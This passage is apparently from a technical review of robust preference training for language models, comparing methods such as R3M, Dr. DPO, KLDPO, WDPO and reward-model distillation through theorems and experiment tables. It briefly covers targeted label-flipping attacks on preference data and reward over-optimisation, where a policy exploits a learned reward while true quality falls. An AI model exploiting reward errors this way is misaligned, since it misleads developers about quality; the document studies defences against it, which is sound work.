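Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards as accurately as training on clean data would, provided that the outliers are few and bounded in size. But the theorem sets the penalty on offsets so high that it corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. The slope of the nominal loss never reaches 1, so any nonzero offset would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Every offset is therefore zero, and R3M reduces to ordinary training. The theorem thus shows that a few outliers do little harm to ordinary training under these assumptions, but it doesn't explain why R3M should do better.

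The case for R3M therefore rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two public preference datasets without adding noise, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged its outputs against those of the model before preference training. R3M won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue, against 59.9% for DPO, and 62.1% on summarisation, against 57.7%. It gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarisation pairs, and Claude disagreed with the labels more often on those pairs than on others. In simulated robot control, the researchers flipped the labels on the clearest pairs. With about a quarter of labels flipped, policies trained on the ordinary reward model earned between 8% and 21% of the return available with the true reward. R3M raised this only to between 16% and 26%.

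Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with random flips, using Pythia 2.8B. The figures are the percentages of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Method | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 |
| Correction (rDPO) | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO led at every noise level. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4, is harder to interpret because it rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. More wrong labels should not improve a model, so the win rates probably reflect something besides resistance to noise.

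Both methods depend on the model already ranking most pairs correctly. If enough labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error, and the correct labels then have high losses and lose influence. This may be why the flip penalty began to outperform Dr. DPO in Jian and Yang's targeted attack once the attacker had flipped many labels.

### Two meanings of robust

"Robust" has different meanings in two older fields, robust optimisation and robust statistics. In robust optimisation, the data are genuine but their proportions may change in future, so a high loss indicates a weakness that could become more common. Robust statistics deals with data that are partly wrong, and because the errors will not recur, points with high loss should be discounted. KLDPO and Mandal and colleagues' method belong to robust optimisation. R3M belongs to robust statistics, and so does Dr. DPO, even though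 it was derived from robust optimisation.

Wu and colleagues also interpret ordinary DPO as robust to a poor reference model, although its formula has no adversary and only picks the best policy within a given distance of the reference. They treat β as the inverse of a radius, so a noisier reference needs a smaller β. In their film-review experiment, β = 0.01 did outperform β = 0.1 when the reference had trained only on low-quality text. A simpler explanation for this result is that a smaller β leaves the model freer to move away from a bad starting point.

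A developer cannot tell from the losses alone whether to give high-loss pairs more or less weight, because that depends on why the losses are high. One practical test would be to have careful annotators relabel a sample of these pairs. The pairs deserve more weight if the annotators confirm most of the original labels, and less weight if they reverse most of them.

### Reward models trained at different radii

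Mandal and colleagues ran the most direct test of the reweighting adversary on reward models. They trained Gemma 2B for two epochs on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with five runs at each radius. They then tested the trained models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard errors.

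| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 82.3 ± 4.1 | 33.6 ± 4.2 | 58.2 ± 5.6 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
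| ρ = 0.8 | 75.4 ± 6.9 | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 56.5 ± 5.7 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The average gain at ρ = 0.2 is 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, about two standard errors. Chat-Hard, the category with the most deceptive pairs, fell by 2.5 points, more than three standard errors. The drop on Chat-Hard is therefore better established than the gain on Reasoning. The Reasoning gain came mostly from one mathematics subset, where accuracy in single runs rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. The six coding subsets changed by a few points or less.

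At ρ = 0.4 and above, the average score falls sharply and the runs differ widely. Mandal and colleagues also break down one run at each radius, and among these the model at ρ = 0.4 scored highest, at 74.6. Even the run at ρ = 1 scored 73.4, against a five-run average of 46.4. Training at large radii apparently succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others, which is unsurprising if one or two pairs dominate each step. Testing only one seed could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the method.

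The gains did not carry over to a larger model. Mistral 7B scored 79.3 with the nominal loss, 77.6 at ρ = 0.1, 78.8 at ρ = 0.2 and 69.1 at ρ = 0.4. With chi-squared divergence, Gemma 2B improved from 73.0 to 74.5 at ρ = 0.2 and then fell to 67.5 at ρ = 0.3, but single runs vary too much for the increase to mean much. On new pairs from the training distribution, accuracy fell gradually from 76.5% with the nominal loss to 75.4% at ρ = 1, as one would expect from a method that gives up some average performance to improve the worst case.

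The DPO version behaves quite differently. Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same pairs and used its implicit reward to rank test pairs from the in-distribution Unified-Feedback dataset and two other datasets.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
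| ρ = 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

In-distribution accuracy is still rising at ρ = 1, where reward-model training had failed, but with Mistral 7B it rose from 69.5% to 72.2% at ρ = 0.6, then fell to 69.6% at ρ = 1. The training and test data have the same mix, so protection against a changed mix can't explain these gains. A more likely explanation is that the ordinary DPO model was undertrained. After one epoch it ranked 61% of new pairs correctly, against 76.5% for the separate reward model, and concentrating on the pairs it got wrong may have sped up its learning. Training ordinary DPO for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would test this.

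Mandal and colleagues also reweighted the prompts in the final stage of RLHF, favouring those on which the policy earned a low reward. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT Bench, but at larger radii it mostly fell back to around the starting level.

KLDPO has had larger reported gains in settings with few labelling errors. Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and had a reward model pick the best and worst, so every label agreed with that model's scores. On an instruction-following benchmark, KLDPO scored 0.74 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.55 for DPO, and up to 0.75 with an 8-billion-parameter one, against 0.62. Mathematics scores were as high as 0.24 with KLDPO, against 0.03 with DPO, for the larger model, while scores on multistep reasoning in stories were 0.36 or lower, against 0.44. The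 larger DPO model's mathematics score was also below the smaller one's 0.08, which suggests that DPO training had damaged the larger model. If so, KLDPO's advantage may be that it did less damage.

In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded fearful text and tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO and a Wasserstein variant stayed steady. The training labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, so some favoured angrier text, and KLDPO could give this minority more weight. This robustness requires more data: for log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that KLDPO's error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, compared with the square root for DPO.

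### Theorems on when the weights make no difference

Two groups of theorems show, for different reasons, that reweighting can leave the learned classifier unchanged. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that accuracy counts every error equally. An adversary who can only reweight examples therefore gains nothing by preferring one error to another, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. Under chi-squared divergence, an error rate of e can rise to e + √(ρe(1 − e)). At ρ = 0.5, a model with 10% errors has a worst case of 31%, and one with 20% has a worst case of 48%. The model with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case rate, until the worst case reaches 100%. Choosing a reward model by its worst-case ranking accuracy is therefore the same as choosing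 by plain accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also prove a result for the smooth losses that training uses instead of accuracy. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, training on the reweighted loss still yields a classifier that is optimal for the original distribution. The theorem requires a differentiable divergence function, so it covers Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence but not total variation. The repeated-label formula for KLDPO is an example. It divides the log-odds by 1 + 1/τ, which shrinks the margin but never changes its sign. Only the sign matters for a classifier, so the reweighting doesn't change its decisions, but for a reward model the size of the margin matters as well.

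The other result applies to limited data and to any differentiable model, including neural networks. Any solution that reweighted training converges to is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. For example, KLDPO at τ = 1 has the same solutions as minimising the average exponential loss, exp(−m), whose slope at a margin of −2 is 7.4, compared with 0.88 for the logistic loss. In tests with linear models on eight datasets, reweighting single examples never lowered the average error rate, and on one dataset it raised the rate from 25.2% to 30.8%.

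Hu and colleagues address this by letting the adversary reweight only whole groups, which the developer defines in advance. On a letter-recognition task with groups defined by class, this reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. For preference data, the groups could be topics or pools of annotators. A wrong label then gains weight only if its whole group does, so isolated labelling errors matter much less. However, a group whose labels are systematically wrong would still gain weight.

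Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a different reason, which lies in the training process. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which here means ordinary training. Their theorems cover any method that minimises a weighted average of losses, even if the weights change at every step.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Whatever the example weights, every training step adds a combination of the example inputs to the parameters. Exactly one setting of the parameters that such steps can reach fits every example. If the training error goes to zero, the model must therefore end at that setting, and the weights affect only how it gets there. Zhai and colleagues demonstrate this with six images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training, training with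 fixed weights and training against an adversary that reweights groups all converge to the same parameters.

The preference loss is logistic, so the margins grow forever and the parameters never converge, but their direction does. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that this direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin, again whatever the weights. Roughly, this is because the loss at a large margin m is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by a weight k gives exp(−(m − log k)). A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which is negligible once margins reach the hundreds.

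Extending this to neural networks takes more assumptions. For very wide networks, Zhai and colleagues need a penalty on the size of the parameter changes to keep them finite. They then show that if the training error is close to zero, the example weights do not affect the sign of the prediction, except where the classifier is nearly undecided. The penalty makes the example weights matter only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. A flip penalty would not make them matter either, since a sufficiently flexible model could bring every pair to its target margin under any positive weights.

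These theorems match earlier results for group DRO, a method that reweights groups. Zhai and colleagues recount that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that, without regularisation, the method's advantage disappeared after enough epochs. Strong regularisation preserved the accuracy on the worst group but lowered training accuracy, and early stopping helped on some easy tasks. Zhai and colleagues also cite broader comparisons on realistic data in which such methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

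### Whether reward models meet the conditions

Reward models usually train for only one or two epochs, so they do not meet most of the conditions in Zhai and colleagues' theorems. Mandal and colleagues' reward models are typical.

| Condition | Mandal and colleagues' reward models |
|---|---|
| Training loss close to zero | Very unlikely after two epochs |
| Training continues until convergence | No |
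| Linear model or very wide network | No; they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters in a pretrained model |
| Every example keeps a positive weight | No; total variation sets some weights to zero |
| Little or no regularisation | Largely; weight decay was zero and dropout was 5% |

The training loss is the most important condition. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so its accuracy on training pairs is also its accuracy on unseen ones. The finished model ranked about 76% of new pairs correctly, so during the first epoch it must have ranked roughly a quarter or more of the pairs against their labels. A second epoch could improve the fit, but probably not enough to bring the loss on every pair close to zero. The DPO models, which were trained for one epoch and reached 61% accuracy, were even further from fitting every pair.

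The results by radius support this more directly. The reward models' average score fell from 72.9 at ρ = 0.2 to 46.4 at ρ = 1, whereas it would have stayed about the same if the weights had made no difference.

KLDPO comes closer to meeting the conditions because its weights are always positive and become equal as all the losses approach zero. Dr. DPO may not meet them, because the weight of a mislabelled pair can shrink towards zero before the model fits that pair.

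Reweighting can work when training is short, but mislabelled pairs are then still among those with the highest losses, so the adversary gives them more weight. Longer training would remove that extra weight only by making the model fit the wrong labels.

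## Adversaries that move prompts and responses

The adversaries discussed so far leave the text of each preference pair unchanged. In use, however, a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, to prompts worded differently from those in its dataset. Another family of methods lets the adversary alter the prompt and responses, and trains the model to rank the altered pair according to the original label. In a linear reward model, this amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights, which is close to ordinary weight decay. For deep networks, only approximations are available. This kind of robustness does little to protect against wrong labels, and one popular approximation slightly increases their influence on the model.

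### Paying to move a pair or to flip its label

The theory comes from logistic regression. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) lets an adversary move inputs and flip labels, subject to a Wasserstein constraint. The change to each example is measured as the distance its input moves, plus a fixed amount κ if its label flips. The average change over the dataset may not exceed the radius ρ.

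Their theorem applies to a reward model whose last layer is linear. Suppose the network turns a prompt and a response into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies these by weights w to get the reward. Let Δ be the features of the response labelled better minus those of the other. The margin is then m = w·Δ, and if the features stay fixed, training the last layer is logistic regression on Δ. The robust problem is to minimise, over w and a number λ that is at least ‖w‖,

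average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + λρ + average of max(0, m − λκ).

The norm ‖w‖ depends on how we measure the adversary's movement. If we use Euclidean distance, ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. If we use the largest change in any single feature, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the lasso penalty.

The number λ is the increase in loss from one more unit of budget. Moving Δ by a distance of one lowers the margin, and so raises the loss, by at most ‖w‖. Flipping a label raises the loss by m and uses κ units of budget, so the adversary prefers flipping when m / ‖w‖ is greater than κ. This ratio is the distance from Δ to the boundary where the model scores the two responses equally. The adversary therefore flips only labels on pairs further than κ from the boundary, starting with those on which the model is most confident.

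In the earlier example of ten pairs, nine have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 6. Here we also set ‖w‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.1.

| Cost of a flip, κ | Adversary's best attack | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Flip the confident label and spend the rest on moving | 0.7 |
| 1 | Flip the confident label | 0.6 |
| 2 | Flip the confident label with probability one half | 0.3 |
| 4 | Move inputs only | 0.2 |
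| Infinite | Move inputs only | 0.2 |

When κ is infinite, the last term of the formula disappears, λ falls to ‖w‖, and the penalty is ρ‖w‖.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017), a longer sequel, explicitly constructs the worst case behind this penalty. The adversary moves a vanishing share of one example's weight extremely far, rather than changing every input slightly, because the logistic loss is steepest at very negative margins. If each pair could move by at most 0.1 instead, a pair with a margin of 3 would lose only 0.2 of that margin, and its loss would rise by 0.01 instead of 0.2. The exact penalty also assumes that features can take any value, but the features of real text cannot.

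### What this says about weight decay

Weight decay usually adds c‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no adversary of this kind produces the squared penalty, but that it has the same solutions as ρ‖w‖ for corresponding values of c and ρ. The two penalties have equal gradients when ρ = 2c‖w‖, so if ‖w‖ = 2, a coefficient c of 0.025 corresponds to a radius ρ of 0.1. Because the radius depends on the size of the trained weights, a developer who fixes c learns the radius only after training.

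In a linear model, weight decay also limits over-trust. If every pair lies at the same distance d from the boundary, then m = d‖w‖, and the penalty ρ‖w‖ equals (ρ/d)·m, which is the flip penalty with radius ρ/d. With ρ = 0.1, the target margin is 2.20 for d = 1 and 3.66 for d = 4, so the penalty allows more confidence when the two responses are further apart in features. If ρ is at least half the length of the average Δ, the best weights are exactly zero.

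None of this applies directly to a network that is still learning its features. Such a network could make all its features ten times larger and the last layer's weights ten times smaller, which would leave every margin the same but reduce the penalty on the last layer by a factor of ten. Weight decay on the earlier layers makes this rescaling harder, but the theorem no longer shows which changes to the text the penalty guards against.

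### Why moving inputs does not cover wrong labels

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe κ as the developer's trust in the labels. An infinite κ means complete trust in every label, which they consider untenable in most applications. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) likewise calls a finite κ the more relevant case in practice.

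Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong answer to the necklace question. An adversary that only changes inputs rewords the question and keeps the label, so training pushes the model to give the same wrong ranking for every nearby wording. The same rewording helps the model generalise when the label is right.

Moving features and flipping labels are not fully separate for preference pairs, because swapping the two responses has the same effect as flipping the label. An adversary that moves features can make this swap by moving Δ to −Δ, a distance of twice the length of Δ. A flip therefore uses little of the adversary's budget ρ when the responses have similar features, and much more when they differ a lot. This is a reasonable model of labelling mistakes on near-ties, but a poor model of an attacker who targets the clearest pairs. With a finite κ, every label flip uses the same amount of the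 budget, κ, so the adversary can flip at most a share ρ/κ of the labels. A developer who chooses ρ = 0.1 and wants to allow for 5% wrong labels would set κ to 2.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with κ = ∞ on six small classification tasks, using medical data, radar data and handwritten digits. Setting κ = 1 improved test accuracy on all six, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, and reduced the average loss on the worst test examples by 4–43%. They attribute the gains to allowing for label errors. However, they added no label noise, and at the same radius a finite κ also gives a stronger penalty, so some of the gain may come from the extra regularisation.

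### The gradient penalty in Wasserstein DPO

Xu and colleagues, whose KLDPO reweights pairs by their losses, also proposed Wasserstein DPO (WDPO). Its ambiguity set limits the average squared distance moved to ρ². The exact problem is intractable for a language model, so they use a 2022 approximation by Gao and colleagues, which replaces the adversary with a penalty:

nominal loss + ρ·√(average of ‖∇ℓ‖²),

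where ∇ℓ is the gradient of one pair's loss with respect to its input. The penalty is large if small changes to the inputs would change the loss a lot. The approximation holds for large datasets, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

The code departs from this formula in two ways. It differentiates with respect to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, because tokens themselves are discrete and have no gradient. It also drops the square root and adds ρ‖∇ℓ‖² for each pair, because averages over the few examples on each processor were too noisy. Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that √x is smaller than x, which would make the new penalty an upper bound on the old one, but this is true only for x above 1. The new penalty is five times the old one when the average squared gradient is 25 and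 only a fifth of it when the average is 0.04, so the ρ in the code is not really a radius.

The approximation also loses the finite target margin. The size of the gradient is the margin's sensitivity to the embeddings divided by 1 + exp(m), where m is the margin, so a margin of 6 divides the sensitivity by about 400. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive, as intended, or by increasing its margins. If a linear model ranks every training pair as labelled, repeatedly doubling all its weights sends both the loss and the penalty to zero.

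The exact problem does not have this loophole. If Δ has length 1 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move 0.25% of the probability from Δ to −Δ. This adds 0.0025m to the loss, which is enough to keep the best margin finite. The gradient does not capture this attack because it only describes the loss near the observed data.

The penalty is counterproductive for a mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly. Such a pair has a negative margin, where the gradient is large, so raising the margin towards the wrong label reduces both the penalty and the loss.

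### Shifting the prompt in TPO

Jian and Yang let the adversary in TPO change only the prompt, and they charge it half the squared distance moved in embedding space. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, including the flip penalty, with respect to the embeddings of the prompt tokens.
2. Shift these embeddings by 0.001 times the gradient, and shorten the shift if its squared length exceeds twice the prompt radius.
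3. Update the model on its loss at the shifted prompt.

Both responses and the reference model see the same shifted prompt, and the response tokens stay as they were.

To a first approximation, this adds 0.0005 times the squared gradient to the loss, so TPO and the WDPO code apply nearly the same kind of penalty. The prompt radius matters only if the shift reaches its limit. Jian and Yang tried radii between 0.0001 and 0.01. To reach the limit, the gradient would need a length of at least 14 at the smallest radius and 141 at the largest. This may be why they found that raising the radius soon stopped making a difference.

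The flip penalty sometimes reverses the direction of the attack. For example, with a label radius of 0.1 and a margin of 3, the loss rises with the margin, so the worst prompt shift is one that makes the model more confident. TPO's separate radii avoid the need to choose an exchange rate κ, but they let the adversary use both budgets in full.

### What a small move means in language

A shifted embedding usually does not correspond to any word. At a prompt radius of 0.01, the shift has a total length of at most 0.14 across all the prompt's tokens. This is probably less than the distance between most pairs of words, so the adversary cannot replace even one word. The number and order of the tokens are fixed, so it also cannot add a word, change the word order or translate the prompt.

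Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of meaning. "Gold" and "silver" appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings, but swapping them can change which answer is right. A long paraphrase may mean the same as the original but share few tokens with it. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of Wasserstein methods, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) stress that the choice of distance determines what an algorithm treats as similar, and they list a badly chosen distance among the causes of failure. Jian and Yang accept that embedding shifts may miss real variation in prompts and suggest trying word substitutions or paraphrases instead.

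A small embedding shift is best understood as a test of smoothness. A model that passes does not change its ranking abruptly near the training prompts. This stability may well extend to new wordings, but we cannot tell from the radius which ones.

### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues tested WDPO mainly on changes in people's preferences rather than changes in wording. In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, WDPO held steady as preferences shifted from fear towards anger.

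A larger experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 separate objectives. Llama 3.2 1B wrote two responses to each prompt, and an equal mix of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, determined the label. Xu and colleagues scored the trained models on five objectives, and WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five for each of three training mixes. They also varied the weights of the two training objectives from all on one to all on the other. WDPO with ρ = 0.005 and ρ = 0.01 was especially robust when the objectives were helpfulness and coherence.

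These results are less clear evidence of robustness than they seem. One of the training mixes combined correctness and helpfulness, two of the five test objectives, and WDPO beat DPO on those as well. Protecting against a shift should slightly reduce performance where nothing has shifted, so the DPO models may have been overtrained. Their training ran for four epochs, whereas in the benchmark experiment below DPO did best after two.

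The penalty in the code also cannot represent a change in preferences, which alters the labels but not the text. The code takes gradients only with respect to embeddings, which in effect makes κ infinite. Any protection against changed preferences must therefore come from the penalty's general smoothing effect.

The benchmark experiment used labels from ArmoRM's overall score. The table gives the share of each benchmark's maximum score.

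| Model and method | Following instructions | Mixed reasoning | Mathematics | Science | Stories | General knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (two epochs) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
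| 3B, WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

WDPO's only sizeable gains were in following instructions, and the 3B model gained much less from WDPO than from KLDPO. Xu and colleagues did not train an 8B model with WDPO because its penalty requires computing a second gradient at every step.

Jian and Yang later included WDPO as a baseline in their own emotion experiment. To test changed preferences, they raised the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8. To test changed prompts, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. In the combined test, they made both changes and also altered the mix of topics. The figures are the percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

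| Test data | Qwen2.5 0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5 0.5B, WDPO | Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Changed prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Changed preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| Combined | 82.6 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

With Qwen, WDPO lost accuracy on unchanged data and gained accuracy on all three kinds of changed data, as a robust method should. With Llama, it had a similar loss on unchanged data but no gain on changed data. When Jian and Yang trained the same Llama model on general chat data, WDPO also scored lower than DPO at following instructions (47.9% against 51.3%), which reverses the main gain that Xu and colleagues had found.

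## Worst cases over the reward function itself

Training a policy against a reward model makes responses with high learned rewards more common, including those whose rewards are high only by mistake. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recount in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score under the learned reward model kept improving, but its score under a stronger "gold" reward model peaked and then declined. Such a policy often produces text that is repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey.

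One defence is to let an adversary act during policy training, after the developer has fitted the reward model. The adversary leaves the labels and texts alone and picks a reward function r from a set 𝓡 of functions that fit the data reasonably well. The policy π solves

max over π, min over r in 𝓡, of E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

This approach is called pessimism. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, the set is a region around the fitted weights of a linear reward model.

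### A high reward based on four comparisons

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Annotators preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and C to B in 3 of 4, and nobody compared A with C. If B's reward is set to zero, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward of log(73/27), or 0.99, and C a reward of log 3, or 1.10. C has the highest reward, but its reward would have been zero if one of the three votes for it had gone to B.

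In this example, the adversary lowers each reward by one standard error. The last two columns show the best policies when β = 0.5 and the reference model assigns equal probability to all three responses.

| Response | Fitted reward | Standard error | Pessimistic reward | Policy for fitted rewards | Policy for pessimistic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 42% | 71% |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 6% | 15% |
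| C | 1.10 | 1.15 | −0.06 | 52% | 14% |

The result depends on using B as the baseline. Preferences determine only differences in reward, so a developer could equally set C's reward to zero. A's reward would then be −0.10 with a standard error of 1.18, the adversary would lower it to −1.28, and the pessimistic policy would favour C. Pessimism therefore works as intended only when the data cover the baseline well.

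### Supervised fine-tuning as a penalty

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the fixed set with a trade-off. Their adversary may choose any reward function in the model class, but a poor fit to the labels counts against it. The policy maximises

min over r of { η·[E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) },

where L is the nominal loss, E_base(r) is the average reward of a baseline policy, and η sets the adversary's strength. Three steps turn this into a loss that is easy to train on:

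1. Swap the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it.
2. For a fixed r, use the known best policy from the derivation of DPO. Its reward minus the KL term is β·log Z, where Z is the normalising constant.
3. Write r as β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z. The log Z terms cancel, which leaves the DPO loss minus ηβ·E_base[log π], plus a constant.

The extra term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline. The swap in the first step needs a convexity condition, which linear reward models satisfy but neural networks generally don't.

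In the example above, the preferred response is A 73 times, B 28 times and C 3 times. Minimising the new loss with β = 0.5 gives the following results.

| | No adversary | η = 0.005 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Reward of C | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Probability of A | 42% | 53% | 77% |
| Probability of C | 52% | 40% | 12% |

C's reward falls much further than A's because four comparisons contribute little to the nominal loss, so the adversary can contradict them cheaply.

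Liu and colleagues give an example in which one label marks response a as better than response b, and a third response, c, is unlabelled. DPO and the flip penalty both let probability shift to c, but adding the SFT term to the DPO loss moves all the probability to a. The margin between a and b is still infinite, so if the label is wrong, the policy gives the worse response every time.

Liu and colleagues prove that their policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. The bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor exceeds 22,000 at R = 5, so the theorem guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size.

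In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the new method to DPO in 56% of comparisons for a model based on Mistral 7B and 54% for one based on Gemma 7B. With 150 prompts each, neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the new method's length-controlled win rate was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for the Mistral model, and 15.5% against 15.4% for the Gemma model. Liu and colleagues also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability during training than under DPO, and took this as a sign of less over-optimisation. However, the SFT term raises that probability directly, so the higher probability is weak evidence about quality.

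### Families of reward models

If the baseline is the reference model instead, the extra term becomes KL(π_ref‖π), up to a constant. Fisch and colleagues add this divergence to the DPO loss with weight γ and call the result pessimistic DPO. They analyse a single pair, holding the preferred response's probability fixed and estimating the divergence from the two responses alone. The best margin is then log(β/γ − 1), the target margin of a flip penalty with radius γ/β.

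Fisch and colleagues' main method, reward model distillation, restores the separate reward model. The developer first trains a reward model, then trains the policy with a squared loss until its implicit margins match the reward model's. These target margins are finite, unlike DPO's when each comparison has only one label. To allow for errors in the reward model, the method can use a family of reward models and maximise the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference across that family. A small family may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but a very large one forces the policy to stay near the reference, because almost any change will score badly under some member.

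Fisch and colleagues state that the best pessimistic policy is whichever of the family members' optimal policies is closest to the reference policy. This holds if the family includes all averages of its members, but it can fail for a short list of reward functions. Suppose two reward functions rank two responses in opposite orders. Any move away from the reference lowers the expected reward under one of them, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference itself, which is optimal for neither. The loss used in practice follows the theorem. It trains the policy to match whichever member it already fits best and penalises divergence from the reference.

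Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summarisation data in which length was a misleading cue. An "oracle" reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, and tended to favour longer summaries. They selected training sets that varied in how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time. The family had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat DPO, and distillation from the family generally did best. When they won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO did not improve on distillation.

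The family's success depended on knowing which bias to vary. A family of checkpoints from one training run gave no improvement. On ordinary helpfulness data, to which Fisch and colleagues had added no bias, the family method won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

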